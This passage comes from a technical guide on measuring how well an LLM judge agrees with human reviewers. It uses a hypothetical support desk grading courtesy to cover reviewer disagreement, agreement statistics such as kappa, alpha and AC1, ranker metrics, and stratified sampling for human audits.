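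The study is small, and its participants were inventing criteria for an unfamiliar task in a single session, so it doesn't show how quickly a trained team's settled standard would change. But something similar happened with politeness when Kumar's two Hindi raters agreed on only half the texts and needed a more detailed manual.

Reviewers at the support desk might begin by failing every reply that mentions a customer's mistake. After reading thirty conversations about forgotten passwords, they might decide to allow a plain statement of what went wrong. This improves the standard, but the earlier labels follow a different rule from the later ones, and a judge still using the old rule would seem to have suddenly become less accurate. The desk should date each version of the standard and regrade older conversations affected by the change before it compares the judge's results over time.

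A standard can also slip without anyone deciding to change it. Shankar and colleagues found that people reinterpreted criteria to fit the model's output. Similarly, reviewers who read curt replies all day may come to regard them as normal. To detect this, the desk can mix a few unmarked old conversations into the current batch and see whether reviewers still give them the same verdicts.

### When reviewers split three to two

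Suppose a customer asks for the second time when a refund will arrive. The agent replies, "As I said in my last message, refunds take five working days. I'm sorry about the duplicate charge. Yours should arrive on Friday." Three of five reviewers find this discourteous because they read "As I said" as scolding the customer for asking again. The other two think the agent is referring to an earlier message.

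| Method | Reference label | If the judge passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Discourteous | The judge is wrong |
| Decision by a senior reviewer | Either, here "courteous" | The judge is right |
| Keeping the spread | 60% discourteous | The judge agrees with two reviewers in five |

A majority vote is simple, and Chrome for Developers recommends it once three or more experts have graded each sample. But it counts the judge's error here as if all five reviewers had objected. The result may also depend on which reviewers graded the reply. If 60% of all possible reviewers would object to the reply, a majority will object in about 68% of random panels of five, so almost a third of panels would give the opposite label. If 90% would object, a majority will object in about 99% of panels.

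Another option is adjudication, in which a senior reviewer settles the disputed cases. Singh and colleagues sent conversations with high disagreement to a fourth, senior annotator instead of using a majority vote. At the support desk, the senior reviewer might decide that the rule on blame covers only the original problem, label the reply courteous and add the decision to the written standard. Adjudication works well when somebody has overlooked a fact or the rules don't cover the case. But when the dispute is a matter of taste, it replaces the taste of five people with that of one.

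Readers should also check which human verdicts a published comparison used. Singh and colleagues had three annotators and a procedure for disputes, but they compared the language models with the first annotator's scores rather than an average of all three.

The desk can instead record the share of reviewers who objected, here 60%. A judge that predicts 0.6 then has no error, while one that predicts 0.1 has a squared error of 0.25. But five reviewers give only a rough estimate of wider opinion. Even if only 30% of all possible reviewers would object to a reply, about 16% of five-person panels would have a majority against it.

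### When both verdicts are reasonable

Some reviewers in a 3–2 split may themselves be undecided. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that a form that allows only one answer hides their indecision, and that a team relying on such answers can choose the wrong LLM judge.

Suppose ten reviewers read two replies. Those who think both verdicts are reasonable give the agent the benefit of the doubt and choose "courteous".

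| Number of reviewers who | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only "discourteous" reasonable | 2 | 2 |
| Consider both verdicts reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Consider only "courteous" reasonable | 4 | 8 |
| Choose "discourteous" if allowed one answer | 2 | 2 |
| Accept "discourteous" as a reasonable verdict | 6 | 2 |

Two of the ten reviewers object to each reply, so the replies look identical if each reviewer gives only one answer. But six reviewers think it would be reasonable to call Reply A discourteous, and only two think so of Reply B.

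Suppose the desk wants a supervisor to see any reply that at least half the reviewers could reasonably call discourteous. That includes Reply A but not Reply B. Two judges differ only on replies like A, which the strict judge flags and the lenient one passes. If a test of 1,000 replies includes 50 like A, the lenient judge will agree with the majority labels five percentage points more often. The desk will therefore choose the lenient judge, which misses all 50.

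In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues write the general relationship as

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ describes which verdicts, or combinations of verdicts, reviewers would consider reasonable after reading carefully. E represents lapses of attention, F represents how people choose one answer when they accept several, and O is the distribution of answers the analyst sees. The paper proves that even if nobody makes a mistake, O is not enough to recover θ unless the form has a separate answer for each combination of verdicts. F may also differ between people and models. If undecided reviewers tend to pass a reply and an undecided judge tends to flag it, they will disagree even though they read it the same way.

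Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks and found that the standard method sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by allowing several answers. The size of this gap depends on how many raters are undecided.

The earlier version shows this with a test of five judges on toxic online comments. The data had only one answer per rater, so Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions about how often people who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. At assumed rates up to 20%, choosing the judge that agreed most with the majority still gave the best judge. At 30%, the judge chosen this way matched the human decisions for 55% of comments, while another would have matched 84%.

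A simple remedy is to add a third answer, "either verdict is reasonable", and tell reviewers to use it whenever they would accept both. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a form with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on a form without it. Real reviewers might overuse the new answer to avoid hard decisions. A calibration session could help correct this.

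### Predicting how many people would object

A verifier could be trained to predict the share of reviewers who would object to a reply, which is different from predicting how likely a majority is to object. If 90% of reviewers would object, the predicted share should be 0.90, but the predicted chance of a majority objecting on a panel of five should be 0.99.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, apply a similar idea to comparisons between replies. A single reward model has to rank one reply above the other, however evenly people are divided. The researchers instead train a group of reward models and give each a weight. If 60% of people prefer one reply, the models that prefer it should have 60% of the total weight. They call a group with this property "pairwise calibrated", and measure its error as

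E[(p̂ − p)²],

where p is the share of people who prefer the first reply, p̂ is the weighted share of models that do, and E is the average over pairs of replies.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models a calibrated group needs to bring the error down to ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are. They also prove that a team can remove models with extreme preferences and lose only a limited amount of accuracy. In their experiments, the groups had a lower error than the best possible single reward model.

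A support desk cannot use the method to learn which customers dislike a reply, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same shares. The models also only compare replies, so a desk that wants to judge single conversations would have to train its verifier on the share of reviewers who failed each one.

The main argument for predicting the share of reviewers who choose each label is that a majority label can hide a minority's objection. If a fifth of customers dislike agents using their first names, majority labels will never show it.

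An operator still needs a single decision on whether to send a draft or take a mark off a worker. Halpern and colleagues suggest several ways to use a group of models, including choosing one at random according to its weight, which they recommend for creative work such as writing stories. Random choice would be a poor way to grade employees, because two people who wrote the same reply could receive different marks.

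A fixed cut-off on the predicted share solves that problem, and the desk can set different cut-offs for different purposes. It might offer coaching when 40% of reviewers would object but reduce a worker's score only when 90% would. The desk can still follow the majority of all reviewers by setting the cut-off at 50%.

Measuring shares requires several reviewers for each conversation. With five instead of one, the desk can cover only a fifth as many conversations for the same effort. Some disagreement comes from mistakes, such as missing an apology or misunderstanding the company's policy. The desk should correct those before training, or the verifier will learn to predict reviewers' mistakes along with their opinions.

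## Choosing a measure of agreement

Once each sampled conversation has a reference label, an analyst can count how often the judge's verdict matches it. At the support desk, the two matched on 94% of conversations, but a judge that never flagged anything would have matched on 92%. When a fault is rare, a judge that cannot recognise it can still agree with reviewers almost all the time.

### Correcting for chance

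Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

To find Pe, the analyst assumes that the reviewers' and the judge's verdicts are independent, with "discourteous" rates of 8% and 10%. Both verdicts would then be "discourteous" for about 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% of conversations and "courteous" for about 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8%, so Pe is 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. For the judge that never flags anything, Pe and Po are both 0.92, so kappa is 0.

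Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De.

Do is the observed disagreement, 0.06. De is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pooled set would differ. The pool has 2,000 verdicts, 180 "discourteous" and 1,820 "courteous", so De is 2 × 180 × 1,820 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.164. Alpha is also 0.63. With one judge and one reference label per conversation, the choice between alpha and kappa matters little.

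Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates Pe differently. With two categories,

Pe = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average of the two rates of saying "discourteous", here 0.09. That gives 0.164 again, but AC1 treats as expected agreement what alpha treats as expected disagreement. The result is (0.94 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164), or 0.93.

The table gives each measure for the desk's original judge, the same judge after the unnoticed change, and the judge that never flags anything.

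| | Original judge | Changed judge | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95.7% | 98.9% | 100% |

After the change, the judge misses twice as many discourteous conversations, yet percent agreement and AC1 both rise. Kappa falls by only 0.04, which an operator could easily attribute to chance. Per 1,000 conversations, misses rise by 20 and wrongful flags fall by 30, and none of the four agreement measures distinguishes between these two types of error.

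An operator should therefore read sensitivity and specificity together, along with the share of conversations that reviewers found discourteous. Anyone can rebuild the whole table from these three figures and count the errors of each kind. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because a judge that flagged everything would score 100%. Sensitivity also depends on only 80 conversations in every 1,000, so it has a larger sampling error than percent agreement. Kappa is worth reporting too, mainly because an analyst can also calculate it between two reviewers and compare that result with the judge's.

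### The prevalence paradox

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, as well as on how often the raters agree. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in a pair of 1990 papers titled *High agreement but low kappa*. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with invented sets of 100 cases. In one set, two raters each say "yes" about half the time and agree on 85 cases, which gives a kappa of 0.70. In another, they also agree on 85 cases, but one says "yes" 90 times and the other 85 times, and kappa is only 0.32. In the most extreme, both raters say "yes" 95 times and agree on 90 cases, and kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

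The last result can be defended, even though it looks absurd. Each rater said "no" five times, but they never said it about the same case. Those 100 cases therefore give no evidence that the raters agree on what counts as a "no".

Kappa is harder to defend against Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox, that it can be higher when two raters differ more in how often they say "yes". In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's sets, the raters agree on 60 cases, but kappa is 0.13 when they say "yes" 60 and 70 times and 0.26 when they say it 60 and 30 times. A respectable kappa therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge flags about as many conversations as reviewers do.

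Gwet proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). In kappa, Pe, the agreement expected by chance, can take any value from 0 to 1. Gwet argues that it should never exceed 0.5, which is how often two people would agree if they tossed coins. In AC1 it cannot exceed 0.5 (*High Agreement and High Prevalence*).

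*A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* favours AC1 over kappa because AC1 was closer to percent agreement. Four pairs of clinicians assessing people for schizoid personality disorder agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, while kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1.00. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different statistic, B, which also stayed close to percent agreement when most cases fell into one category.

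AC1 and B stay close to percent agreement, which is a drawback for a support desk because even a useless judge can have high percent agreement. The judge that never flags anything has an AC1 of 0.91 and a B of 0.92. A judge that flagged 8% of conversations at random would agree with reviewers 85% of the time. Its kappa would be 0, which is appropriate for random flagging, but its AC1 would be 0.83.

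AC1 also depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction. The figures below are for the desk's original judge if its sensitivity stayed at 75% and its specificity at 95.7% while the share of discourteous conversations varied.

| Discourteous conversations | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8% | 94% | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 95% | 0.37 | 0.95 |

Kappa suits the desk's question better than AC1 because it is 0 whenever the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the reviewers'. But as defenders of AC1 rightly point out, a low kappa may be due more to a shortage of discourteous conversations than to a poor judge. Kappa is therefore unsuitable for comparing judges on two desks with very different rates of discourtesy, or one judge before and after a training course that made agents more polite.

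*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values cannot be compared with AC1 values. The conventional labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", also do not apply to AC1, although the paper on personality disorders uses them for both.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on each verdict separately. Agreement on "discourteous" is twice the number of conversations that both sides flagged, divided by the total number of flags: 2 × 60 / (80 + 100), or 0.67. This is the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. For "courteous" the figure is 0.97. After the judge changes, the two figures are 0.62 and 0.97. They work well for comparing two reviewers when neither is the reference, but sensitivity and specificity are more direct when one side is the reference label.

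### Graded scores and ceiling effects

For graded scores, analysts can use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κw = 1 − Σ wij Oij / Σ wij Eij.

Oij is the share of conversations that reviewers graded i and the judge graded j, and Eij is the share expected by chance. The weight wij is often (i − j)², which makes an error of two grades count four times as much as an error of one. With only two categories, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa, so it is 0.63 and 0.59 on the desk's two tables.

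In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, reviewers grade 20 as rude, 30 as curt and 50 as courteous. Two judges each give the same totals and match the reviewers on 60 conversations. Judge A is off by one grade on the other 40. Judge B is off by one grade on 20 and confuses rude with courteous on 20. Ordinary kappa is 0.35 for both. Weighted disagreement is 0.40 for Judge A and 1.00 for Judge B, compared with 1.22 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.67 for A and 0.18 for B.

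Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, used simulations to argue that weighted kappa is the appropriate statistic for ordinal scales. Measures that count only exact matches can be badly misleading when scales differ in length. Kumar and colleagues found that experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on a three-point empathy scale and 32.0 on a seven-point one, but their mean weighted kappa was higher on the seven-point scale, at 0.60 against 0.46.

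Weighted kappa still falls when nearly all the scores are the same. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that offer emotional support over many conversations, using GPT-4o to score the dialogues from 1 to 5. The researchers checked these scores against human ratings on a sample of 30 dialogues for each of two versions of the same model. One version received the user's full history, and the other retrieved a few relevant past sessions.

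| | Full history | Retrieved sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 86.7% |
| Average difference in score | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The judge's scores matched human scores more often on the version with retrieved sessions, yet weighted kappa was far lower. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, where most scores are at or near the top of the scale. The human raters had given mostly top marks, and in the main experiment GPT-4o's average for this version was 4.90 on each of the three qualities it rated. With so little variation, chance agreement is very high, and a few mismatches can greatly reduce kappa.

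Chen and colleagues conclude that exact agreement and the average difference describe the judge better here, and that the judge captures meaningful distinctions between dialogues. Their explanation of the low kappa is convincing, but the conclusion goes too far for this version. If nearly every human score was a 5, a judge that always answered 5 would have matched about as often. The sample contained so few poor dialogues that neither the kappa of 0.19 nor the 86.7% agreement shows whether GPT-4o would recognise one. Testing this would require finding or writing more poor dialogues, since adding good ones wouldn't help.

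### Why a lenient judge can correlate perfectly

Papers on graded scores often report a correlation instead of kappa. Pearson's correlation between reviewers' scores x and a judge's scores y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. The formula subtracts each side's own average before comparing them, so any constant difference between the two disappears. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, and adding a point to every score doesn't change the ranks.

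If reviewers score four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1. But if a score of 2 or below means failure, the reviewers fail two conversations and the judge fails one. Quadratically weighted kappa is 0.71, which reflects the difference in scores. The simplest measure is the average of the judge's score minus the reviewers' score, which is +1 here, and its sign shows the direction of the error.

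Ng and colleagues found something similar when they chose a judge for simulated complaints. Three people scored 200 dialogues from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared five language models' scores with the combined human scores. These are the results for how the agent treated the customer.

| Judge | Spearman correlation | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.30 |
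| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Llama and Qwen ranked the dialogues nearly as well as GPT-5 did, but their average error was twice as large. Leniency probably accounts for much of that error. When several judges scored the same conversations handled by a GPT-5 agent, GPT-5 gave an average overall mark of 3.92, Llama 4.35 and Qwen 4.48. The average error ignores the direction of each mistake, so it cannot distinguish a lenient judge from an erratic one. This distinction matters because a team can correct consistent leniency by adjusting the scores, but not erratic scoring.

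Ng and colleagues chose GPT-5 as their main judge because it did consistently well on all three qualities they measured. GPT-4o mini was slightly better than GPT-5 on treatment of the customer by both measures, but on whether the outcome was appropriate it had the largest error of the five judges, 0.63 points. A desk that cares only about tone should choose its judge based on the figures for tone.

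### Measures for rankers

A ranker has no cut-off, so sensitivity and specificity don't apply. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the ranker scores the reviewers' preferred reply higher. Both replies should answer the same message, or the ranker may score well by detecting which customer's problem was easier to handle politely. Random guessing would score about 50%. If the analyst randomises which reply comes first, neither "first" nor "second" is rare as the correct answer, so pairwise accuracy avoids the prevalence paradox.

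When the ranker orders several replies, analysts often use a rank correlation. Kendall's tau is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that the ranker and reviewers put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Both are therefore the same information on different scales.

Suppose reviewers rank four drafts A, B, C, D, from most to least courteous. One ranker gives A, C, B, D and another gives B, A, C, D. Each gets five of the six pairs right, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 83%, a tau of 0.67 and a Spearman's correlation of 0.8. But if the desk sends just the top draft, only the first ranker has chosen correctly. A desk that uses a ranker this way should also report how often its first choice is the reviewers' first choice.

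Reviewers often disagree about which of two replies is more courteous, and majority labels can then make a poor ranker look as good as a better one. For example, five reviewers might judge each of 100 pairs and be unanimous on 60 but split 3–2 on the other 40.

| | Ranker X | Ranker Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches reviewers on unanimous pairs | 57 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Matches the majority on split pairs | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
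| Pairwise accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Average share of reviewers who agree | 77% | 72% |

Ranker Y makes three times as many mistakes on the unanimous pairs, and makes up for them on the split pairs, where a different panel might well have voted the other way. Dropping the split pairs would reveal this but would also make the task look easier than it is. It is better to report accuracy on unanimous and split pairs separately.

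If the desk wants a single figure, it can give the ranker credit equal to the share of reviewers who agree with its choice. Matching a unanimous panel earns 1, and a choice on a 3–2 split earns 0.6 or 0.4. The last row of the table shows the average credit, which is also the chance that the ranker agrees with a reviewer picked at random. No ranker could score more than 84% on these pairs, because the best choice on a split pair earns only 0.6.

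Reviewers should also be able to answer "no difference". When a ranker has to choose between two equally courteous replies, neither choice is an error, so the desk should leave those pairs out of the accuracy figure and report how many there were.

### Comparing the judge with reviewers

A kappa of 0.6 between judge and reviewers would be disappointing if reviewers agreed with one another at 0.9, but quite good if they agreed at 0.5. When the reference label combines several people's verdicts, a judge can agree with it more than the reviewers agree with one another, so agreement between reviewers is not an upper limit on the judge's score.

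In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three people with qualitative research experience rate 100 excerpts from interviews conducted by AI systems. They measured agreement among the three raters with Krippendorff's alpha, and then agreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the median human rating.

| What the rater judged | Among people | Model and median |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting questions to the answers | 0.70 | 0.80 |
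| Logical flow of the questions | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Leading questions | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Support and rapport | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Unclear questions | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The model exceeded the human figure on three of the five measures. Similarly, in Ng and colleagues' study, pairs of people had an average correlation of 0.81 on treatment of the customer, while GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.87 with their combined scores.

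A judge can match the majority verdict of three reviewers more often than two reviewers match each other, even if it is no more reliable than any one of them. If each reviewer gives the verdict most people would give 80% of the time, and their lapses are independent, two reviewers agree on 68% of conversations: 64% when both give the usual verdict and 4% when neither does. A majority of three gives the usual verdict about 90% of the time, because the other two usually outvote one person's lapse. A judge exactly as reliable as one reviewer will match that majority on 74% of conversations, six points above the agreement between two reviewers. A judge that always gave the usual verdict would match the majority on about 90%.

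Mistakes in the reference label therefore set the limit at 90% in this example. A larger panel would raise it. Real reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent, since people who trained together may share a blind spot. A judge that has learned the same blind spot from their labels will score well even though it repeats their mistakes.

For a fair comparison, the analyst should measure the judge's agreement with each reviewer separately and average the results, then average the agreement across all pairs of reviewers, using the same statistic and conversations. In the example, a judge as reliable as one reviewer would then score 68%, the same as the reviewers.

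The desk should make the same comparison for sensitivity, because the judge and a reviewer can have the same kappa but make different mistakes. With at least four reviewers, the analyst can set one aside, take the majority verdict of three others as the reference, and calculate the sensitivity of both the judge and the reviewer who was set aside. If reviewers typically catch 70% of the conversations that a majority of three colleagues consider discourteous and the judge catches 50%, the judge is worse than a reviewer at finding rudeness, even if its kappa is the same.

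## Drawing the sample for human review

Reading time limits how many human verdicts a desk can collect. The reviewers in Singh and colleagues' study took about 24 to 36 minutes per voice-agent case, or 10 to 15 cases in a six-hour day. At that pace, 300 reviews a week would occupy four to six people full time. They compared three versions of each interaction and traced speech-recognition errors, so someone who reads a chat only for courtesy should be much faster, but even at four minutes each, 300 chats take 20 hours.

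Suppose the support desk can afford 300 reviews a week from its 20,000 conversations. It then has to decide which 300.

### Random samples and samples split by verdict

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so an analyst can estimate any of the desk's figures directly from it. These include sensitivity, specificity, the share of conversations that are discourteous, and precision, which is the share of the judge's flags that reviewers agree with. The desk's original judge has a precision of 60%.

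Few of the 300 conversations help to measure sensitivity, however, because on average only 24 are discourteous. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's estimate and the true figure, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 24) = 0.088,

or about 9 points. In roughly one week in three, the estimate would fall below 66% or above 84% although nothing had changed. The error on precision is also about 9 points, since the sample contains only 30 flagged conversations. Specificity has an error of just 1.2 points because 276 conversations are courteous.

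Halving the error on sensitivity would take four times as many reviews, or 1,200 a week. Pooling four weekly samples has the same effect, provided the judge, the conversations and the standard do not change during the month.

The desk could instead draw 150 conversations from the 2,000 that the judge flags each week and 150 from the 18,000 that it passes. This cuts the error on precision to 4 points, which helps if agents often dispute their flags. But it finds fewer of the judge's misses, which are all among the passed conversations and are needed to estimate sensitivity. Since 2.2% of passed conversations are misses, 150 would contain about three. A random sample of 300 would include about 270 passed conversations, about six of them misses.

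To calculate the error on sensitivity, let A be the share of all conversations that are discourteous and flagged (0.06), and B the share that are discourteous and passed (0.02). Sensitivity is A / (A + B), and its standard error is approximately

√[B² Var(A) + A² Var(B)] / (A + B)²,

where Var is the squared standard error of each share. With 150 reviews from each pile, the result is 10.2 points, slightly worse than for a random sample.

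### Weights for an uneven sample

In the split sample, reviewers would find about 90 discourteous conversations among the flagged ones and three among the passed ones. An analyst who simply pooled the 300 reviews would conclude that the judge catches 96% of discourtesy, when it actually catches 75%, and that 31% of the desk's conversations are discourteous, when the true figure is 8%.

To correct this, each review gets a weight of N / n, where N is the number of conversations in the pile and n is the number that reviewers read at random. A flagged conversation therefore counts as 2,000 / 150, or 13.3 conversations, and a passed one as 18,000 / 150, or 120. Estimated sensitivity is the total weight of the discourteous conversations that the judge flagged, divided by the total weight of all the discourteous conversations that reviewers found. On average, reviewers would find 90 discourteous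 conversations in the flagged sample and 3.33 in the passed sample. After weighting, these represent 90 × 13.3 = 1,200 caught and 3.33 × 120 = 400 missed, so estimated sensitivity is 1,200 / 1,600, or 75%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the same correction for a simple rate as

θ̂ = Σ πj θ̂j,

where πj is the share of the population in pile j and θ̂j is the rate that reviewers find there. The estimate is unbiased if the selection within each pile is random. Its variance is

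Σ πj² (1 − nj / Nj) Sj² / nj,

where Sj² is the variance of the human verdicts within the pile. The term in brackets reduces the error when reviewers read a large part of a pile. It makes little difference at the desk, so the figures here leave it out.

Weighting a conversation requires knowing its chance of selection. If a supervisor picked it because it looked interesting, that chance is unknown, so the conversation can be useful in training but cannot be included in the estimate.

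### Splitting the passed pile by score

Many judges also return a score, and the desk can use it to look for misses where they are most likely. Suppose that of every 900 passed conversations, 100 have scores just short of the cut-off and contain 15 of the 20 misses. The other 800, the clear passes, contain the other five. The table compares four ways to use 300 reviews.

| Reviews each week | Error on precision | Error on sensitivity |
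|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 8.9 points | 8.8 points |
| 150 flagged, 150 passed | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| 33 flagged, 267 passed | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| 50 flagged, 100 borderline passes, 150 clear passes | 6.9 | 6.3 |

With only two piles, the best split for sensitivity is 33 flagged conversations and 267 passed ones, which almost matches the proportion the judge flags and passes overall. Dividing the passed pile by score reduces both errors. With random samples, the desk would need nearly 600 reviews to get an error of 6.3 points on sensitivity.

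The last row is less dependable than it looks, because 150 clear passes contain only about one discourteous conversation on average. In 39% of weeks, reviewers would find none. Each one they find counts as 107 conversations and can lower the estimated sensitivity by about five points. The desk should combine several weeks of reviews before it relies on the figure.

Choi and colleagues tested different ways to allocate reviews, using GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 points when each group received the same number of reviews, and by 2.46 points when reviews were proportional to group size. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse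 than not grouping the answers. Most of the answers were in a few large groups, and equal allocation gave too many reviews to the small ones.

The allocation with the lowest variance, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, takes more reviews from piles that are large or have mixed verdicts:

nj = B πj Sj / Σ πk Sk,

where B is the total number of reviews. It reduced the error in Choi and colleagues' test only slightly further, to 2.41 points. For the desk's overall rate of discourtesy, it would take about 100 flagged conversations, 72 borderline passes and 128 clear passes. The best allocation for sensitivity is different, at about 43, 93 and 164.

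An analyst cannot know Sj before the review, so Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage design in which a pilot of ten reviews from each pile guides the allocation of the rest. They estimate each pile's rate as (x + ½) / (m + 1), where x is the number of positive verdicts among m pilot reviews. A pilot of ten clear passes would contain no discourtesy 94% of the time, and without this adjustment the formula would then assign no further reviews to that pile.

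The pilot results affect how many reviews follow, so averaging the two stages can bias the estimate. Choi and colleagues instead count the pilot conversations as they are, use the second stage to estimate the rate in the remaining conversations, and add the two totals.

### Borderline cases, new products and new languages

A team that wants to move the cut-off learns most from conversations with scores close to it. But a sample of only those conversations cannot show how often the judge is wrong when its scores are far from the cut-off.

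Suppose reviewers measure discourtesy exactly among the flagged conversations and borderline passes, but never read a clear pass. The discourteous conversations they find make up 7.5% of all conversations, but any share of the unread 80%, from none to all, could also be discourteous. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 80%. Choi and colleagues derive limits of this kind for any partial audit. The lower figure is not believable here, but ruling it out requires either making an assumption about the clear passes or reviewing some of them.

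The desk may also want to check a new product or language. If 2% of its conversations are in Korean, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and often none will be discourteous. The desk could treat the 400 Korean conversations a week as a separate pile and review 60. If 8% are discourteous and the judge catches three-quarters of those, the standard error on sensitivity in Korean would be about 20 points after one week and 10 points after four. That is enough to detect a judge that fails badly in Korean, but not one that does slightly worse. Each Korean review has a weight of 400 / 60, or 6.7, so the extra reviews don't distort the desk's overall figures. Every conversation should belong to only one pile, or the weights will count some of them twice.

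### Why rare errors are expensive to measure

A better judge makes fewer mistakes for reviewers to find. If the desk's judge missed two instead of 20 discourteous conversations in every 1,000, a random sample of 300 would contain no misses in 55% of weeks. Even if reviewers found 24 discourteous conversations and the judge had caught them all, its sensitivity could still be as low as 88% at the 95% confidence level.

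*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for statistical calibration, meaning whether scores behave as probabilities. If a model's error rate is ε and an auditor has m labelled cases, no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate when m × ε is well below 1. When m × ε is 1, the auditor expects to see one mistake and has a 37% chance of seeing none. The desk's judge is wrong on 6% of conversations, so m × ε is 18 for 300 reviews. For the six Korean conversations in a random sample, it would be only 0.36 if the judge had the same error rate in Korean.

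Measuring the size of the miscalibration takes more labels than detecting it. With randomly chosen cases, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

(Lε / m)^(1/3),

where L limits how quickly the gap between scores and reality can change as the score changes. The error rate appears in the numerator, so the absolute error is smaller for a better model. But an auditor of a model that is wrong 1% of the time usually wants more precision than an auditor of one that is wrong 10% of the time. If the required precision is proportional to ε, the number of labels grows as 1 / ε², and halving the error rate quadruples the work.

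Having a judge do most of the reading may not reduce the number of human labels needed, because people first have to measure the judge's error rates. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with direct human review for estimating how often a model answers correctly. They tested 56 pairs of models, with one model answering questions and the other judging the answers. Using the judge required fewer human labels than a simple random audit for only six pairs on the text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images.

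Judges that looked accurate could still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct review. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The gap between how often a judge accepted correct answers and how often it accepted wrong ones mattered more than its accuracy.

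The same formula gives a similar answer for the support desk. To estimate the share of discourteous conversations, the desk would need about a third more human labels if it used the judge's corrected verdicts than if people reviewed a random sample. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the desk can get as many discourteous examples as it wants without searching for them.

Lee and colleagues also propose running a pilot with ten examples of each true class, then choosing how many of each to label. In one of their examples, about 200 labels divided equally between the classes give a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. But a desk doesn't know which conversations are discourteous until someone has read them. Finding one takes 12 or 13 reviews if conversations are chosen at random, and fewer than two if they are chosen from those the judge flagged. However, the judge has already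 caught every discourteous conversation in the flagged group, so that group can't be used to estimate how many it misses.

### What active sampling gains

In active sampling, the results so far determine which cases people label next. The two-stage design is a simple version. Wang analyses a more flexible one for calibration, in which the auditor first tests evenly spaced scores to learn where the model is overconfident or underconfident. The auditor then uses the remaining labels at scores where the direction of the error is clear, to measure its size.

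This improves the best achievable error from (Lε / m)^(1/3) to √(ε / m), apart from constant factors. With m = 300 labels, an error rate ε of 6% and L = 1, these expressions give 0.058 and 0.014. Wang also tested the method on three language models' answers to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. With 2,000 labels per model, the errors were between 0.008 and 0.009, although the models had quite different values of L.

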